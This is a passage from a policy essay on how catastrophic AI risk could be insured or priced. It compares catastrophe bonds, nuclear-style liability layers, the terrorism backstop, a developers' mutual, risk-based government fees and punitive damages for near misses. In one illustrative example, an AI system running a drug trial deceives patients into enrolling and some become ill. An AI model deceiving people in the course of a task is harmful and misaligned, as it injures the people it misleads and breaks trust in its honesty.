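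Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. But an investor who held $100 million of AI bonds and bet the same amount against AI shares would lose $20 million on the bet if the shares rose 20%, which is more than a year's coupon on the bonds. A smaller bet would cost less in good years but cover less of the loss in a catastrophe. Pension funds and others with large holdings of AI shares would have the most reason to avoid the bonds, so the natural buyers would be investors who own few of those shares.

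## What to do with losses that no premium can cover

Catastrophe bonds might provide a few hundred million dollars of AI cover at first, and perhaps a few billion if regulators required it. The worst AI losses could be thousands of times larger. A better premium principle won't make those losses insurable. The right remedy depends on why the pricing failed.

### Five ways pricing fails

| Failure | Sign |
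|---|---|
| The formula gives an infinite premium | The price keeps climbing without leveling off as the underwriter raises the limit |
| The price exceeds what any buyer will pay | Insurers give quotes but nobody accepts them |
| The loss exceeds the industry's capital | Above some limit, no insurer will quote at any price |
| No court or insurer would survive to pay | An insurer could sell the policy for a dollar and still make a profit |
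| The price ignores the buyer's care | A careful developer and a careless one of the same size get the same quote |

An infinite premium is the easiest of these problems to fix, because any policy limit makes it finite. But the limit shifts losses above it from the insurer to others without reducing them.

Developers may already be close to the point where cover becomes too expensive or unavailable. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a developer required to buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover to pay 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout also expects that insurers would mostly refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

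A fully collateralized policy costs about 8% whether the annual probability of loss is 0.1% or 0.01%, so an 8% quote is little help in estimating the risk.

An insurer that sold a policy against human extinction would never have to pay a claim. Any premium would be pure profit, so a sensible buyer would offer nothing. If such a policy ever had a price, we couldn't learn anything about the danger from that price.

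### The gap between the premium and the harm

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people, and we value each life at $10 million (both figures are illustrative). The expected harm is:

0.1% × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion a year

A $1 billion policy on the same event has an expected loss of $1 million, one ten-thousandth of the expected harm. This policy is the 0.1% version of Example A, for which the pricing rules gave premiums from $1 million to $80.9 million. Even the highest premium is less than 1% of the expected harm.

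Private insurance would need a $10 trillion limit to close the gap. Investors in catastrophe bonds and similar deals had committed a record $144.5 billion by June 2026, which would cover 1.4% of that limit.

### Layered cover for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. According to Trout, US utilities largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps an operator's liability and pays for an accident in layers.

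The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* explains that plant owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private liability cover at each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors, so the two layers provide $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the contribution to $165.9 million. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer and report that it has made a modest profit from the system.

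Operators pay an ordinary premium only for the private layer. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers to inspect each plant and can add a surcharge if they find problems. Operators pay nothing for the industry's layer until one of them has an accident.

Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to create a $15 billion industry layer. If each had an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing a loss that large, each would expect to pay about $15 million a year, four fifths of it for its competitors' accidents. That would give developers a reason to watch each other. But the layer only works if developers can still pay after an accident, and an AI company whose industry has just caused a catastrophe is less likely to be able to pay than a utility whose customers still need electricity.

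Nuclear insurance also provides the best evidence that insurers can price a rare technological disaster. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers assumed one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Some of that difference could be loading. If the premiums were four times the expected loss and the 1981 study did not adjust for this, the insurers were assuming one accident every 1,600 reactor-years. That rate is still 12.5 times the government figure. The insurers also kept their own exposure small. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

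The liability cap is controversial. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that nobody can write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) defends a cap on AI developers' liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase the amount at stake. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. This objection to a higher cap is weaker if developers are doing too much, and Trout's later work argues that competition may well be pushing them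 to do so.

For the million-death catastrophe, the nuclear scheme's $15.5 billion would pay less than 0.2% of the harm.

### The terrorism backstop

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

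In late 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, though businesses don't have to buy it. After an attack, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums. If the damage exceeds a certain level, the government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums.

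To see how a backstop like this changes a price, suppose an insurer sells the 0.1% version of Example A with a $100 million deductible, and the government pays 80% of the remainder (invented figures). The insurer's share of a $1 billion claim is:

$100 million + 20% × $900 million = $280 million

The premium based on expected shortfall falls from $8.9 million to $2.5 million, but the risk hasn't shrunk. Taxpayers now carry most of it, or other companies do through the surcharges, whether or not they use AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes for AI could spread the losses across society while developers keep the profits.

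Some supporters of government involvement care more about the availability of cover than about safety incentives. For instance, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants a strong insurance market to speed up the use of AI. A backstop suits that aim because it makes cover cheaper and easier to find.

A backstop also depends on Congress renewing it. When the terrorism program briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect immediately, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The current program expires at the end of 2027. The American Public Power Association reports that the House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it, and that senators have proposed adding the extension to a defense bill.

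The existing terrorism insurance program wouldn't cover most AI catastrophes, because it pays only after the government certifies an event as terrorism. A disaster that a model caused by accident wouldn't qualify. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, questions whether the program could work even for a catastrophic cyberattack by terrorists.

### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, and it returns any surplus to them. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose one for frontier AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research.

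Developers have little reason to create a mutual voluntarily, so Trout's earlier plan would require each of them to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and forbid them to insure themselves through captives. If they didn't form a mutual, regulators would make existing insurers form a pool, which would probably charge more.

Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and each has an independent 0.1% annual chance of a claim. A shared fund of $2 billion can pay any single claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year, and an 8% return on the remaining $1.99 billion in the fund costs $159 million, so each member pays about $34 million a year. Buying the same cover separately, with full collateral, would cost each developer $162 million a year.

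Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that two members won't claim in the same year. If their risks are independent, the chance that two will is about 1 in 100,000. If one weakness led all five developers to claim in the same year, the mutual would owe $10 billion and could pay only a fifth of it.

The nuclear industry shows how members of a mutual insurer can discipline each other. Its mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

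AI developers might instead agree on standards that suit them all. Trout notes that this danger depends on liability law. If courts hold a company liable only when it fails to meet industry standards, a monopoly insurer can save money by keeping those standards low. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable precautions, so low standards don't protect it from liability.

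### A government insurer with risk-based fees

A government can insure larger losses than any mutual, but it has often priced them crudely. Nuclear operators once paid for government indemnity according to their plants' maximum power, so running a plant more safely didn't reduce the fee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk that the run creates:

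Fee = sum over possible disasters of (probability × harm)

A run with a 0.1% chance of causing the million-death catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The government would estimate the harm of each disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about its probability.

Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say the annual risk exceeds 0.1%, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 20% would. Those who gave that answer score ln(40 ÷ 20), or 0.69. The others score ln(60 ÷ 80), or −0.29. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

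The reward would have to be enormous to outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee. Trout instead suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers might then exaggerate their competitors' risks, so the survey would also need many independent experts. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Experts who answer honestly can still be wrong, and the fee has no cap to limit the effect of their error. If they said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion, and if they said 1%, it would be $100 billion, or about three quarters of Anthropic's cash.

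The advantage of a fee is that the government collects it before anything goes wrong, so the fee could discourage even risks that might destroy the government. This makes it closer to a tax than to an insurance premium. Trout would spend some of the money on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors.

### Punitive damages for near misses

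Weil would have courts set the price instead. A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system, so Weil would make it pay when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers and deceives patients into joining. Some become ill and sue. The developer would owe ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the larger disaster its system might have caused.

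*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's punitive award:

Award = N × (victim's compensation ÷ total expected compensation) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for a court to make anyone pay for, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the system. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries that courts could compensate.

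Suppose N is $10 billion and a patient receives $2 million of an expected $50 million in compensation. The patient's share of N is 4%, or $400 million. If E_P is 0.2 and E_A is 0.4, the award falls to $200 million.

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe means about one near miss a year, and courts could recover the full $10 billion of expected annual harm by charging $10 billion each time. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, one would happen about every 100 years, and courts would have to charge $1 trillion for it, which no developer could pay.

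Trout objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would vary widely. Developers might also find good lawyers a safer investment than research. Weil himself warns in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a developer could eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. The E_P term should reduce the reward for doing so, but only if courts can estimate E_P.

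### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Government fees and punitive damages both require someone to estimate the cost of events that have never happened. US insurers already make such estimates for terrorism. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government require similar estimates for AI.

Every year the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers to estimate the damage, how much of it they would pay, and how much the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Estimated losses in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance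 program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

The Treasury asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, so these answers aren't prices. A $240 billion disaster has an expected loss of $24 million a year if its annual probability is 0.01%, and $2.4 billion if it is 1%. An underwriter could use the exercise to estimate the size of a loss and how many policies it would affect, but would need another source for the probability.

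*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, repeating the process regularly. In the paper's model, an analyst who relies only on past events gives no weight to disasters that haven't occurred, and each new scenario corrects part of that error. If the estimates are right and the scenarios don't overlap, adding up each scenario's probability times its cost gives a minimum for the expected loss, because the list will still omit some disasters.

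Another problem with an AI exercise is that an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it nothing. The terrorism exercise mostly avoids this problem because insurers have to offer terrorism cover, so many of them would lose money in an attack. For AI, the government would need to ask for the total damage, and for what insurers would owe if courts rejected the exclusions.

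Carpenter and his co-authors expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. Underwriters can only do this if someone asks them for probabilities. Even then, their answers would deserve less trust than the nuclear premiums did, since an insurer that underestimated a hypothetical disaster would lose no money. The damage estimates alone would justify the small cost of the exercise, but an underwriter shouldn't treat the results as market prices.

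### Whether premiums would make developers safer

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could reward a careful AI company. Cyber insurers mostly judge security from questionnaires that miss important technical details. Even after an attack, they may not learn which protections failed, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes don't want a written record that opponents could use in court. Insurers know even less about which safeguards work for AI.

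Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size restrains how much it does, but the effect is small at the limits insurers offer. If a developer paid $81 million a year for $1 billion of cover and the premium rose in line with its computing, using 10% less computing would save it about $8 million a year, which is trivial beside Anthropic's $800 billion of computing commitments. With a government fee of $10 billion, the same reduction would save $1 billion.

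Trout's evidence on whether insurance makes companies more careful is more encouraging. ANI's safety ratings agree fairly well with the nuclear regulator's reports and the industry institute's private index, so specialist insurers can apparently tell a well-run plant from a poor one. Studies of environmental damage have found that compulsory insurance can improve companies' behavior. However, engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier AI.

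To see how much a perfect measure of care would achieve, suppose every insurer, court and government agency could observe a developer's true risk. Suppose also that the developer halves its annual chance of causing the million-death catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, which reduces expected harm by $5 billion a year. The table uses the earlier assumptions for each scheme and prices the private layers with expected shortfall except where noted.

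| Scheme | Developer's annual cost before the improvement | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion private policy | $8.9 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 billion private policy, full collateral | $80.9 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 billion private policy with a terrorism-style backstop | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Nuclear-style layers totaling $15.5 billion | $19 million | $3.7 million |
| Mutual with $2 billion of cover, costs shared in proportion to risk | $34 million | $15 million |
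| Government fee | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Punitive damages, if near misses are common enough | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Only the government fee and punitive damages reward the developer for the full benefit, and they depend on the least certain estimates. Under the other schemes, better risk measurement would hardly matter, because the developer would save at most $15 million a year.

Private insurers would have more influence through the conditions they attach to cover. If the law required a developer to be insured, an insurer could stop it from operating by refusing to cover it without inspections, and that threat would matter far more than a discount. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply here too, since an insurer might demand the wrong safeguards. They prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as California's S.B. 53, although its penalties for major incidents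 are at most $1 million. Insurers could make the same reporting a condition of cover and enforce it without knowing which safeguards prevent catastrophes.
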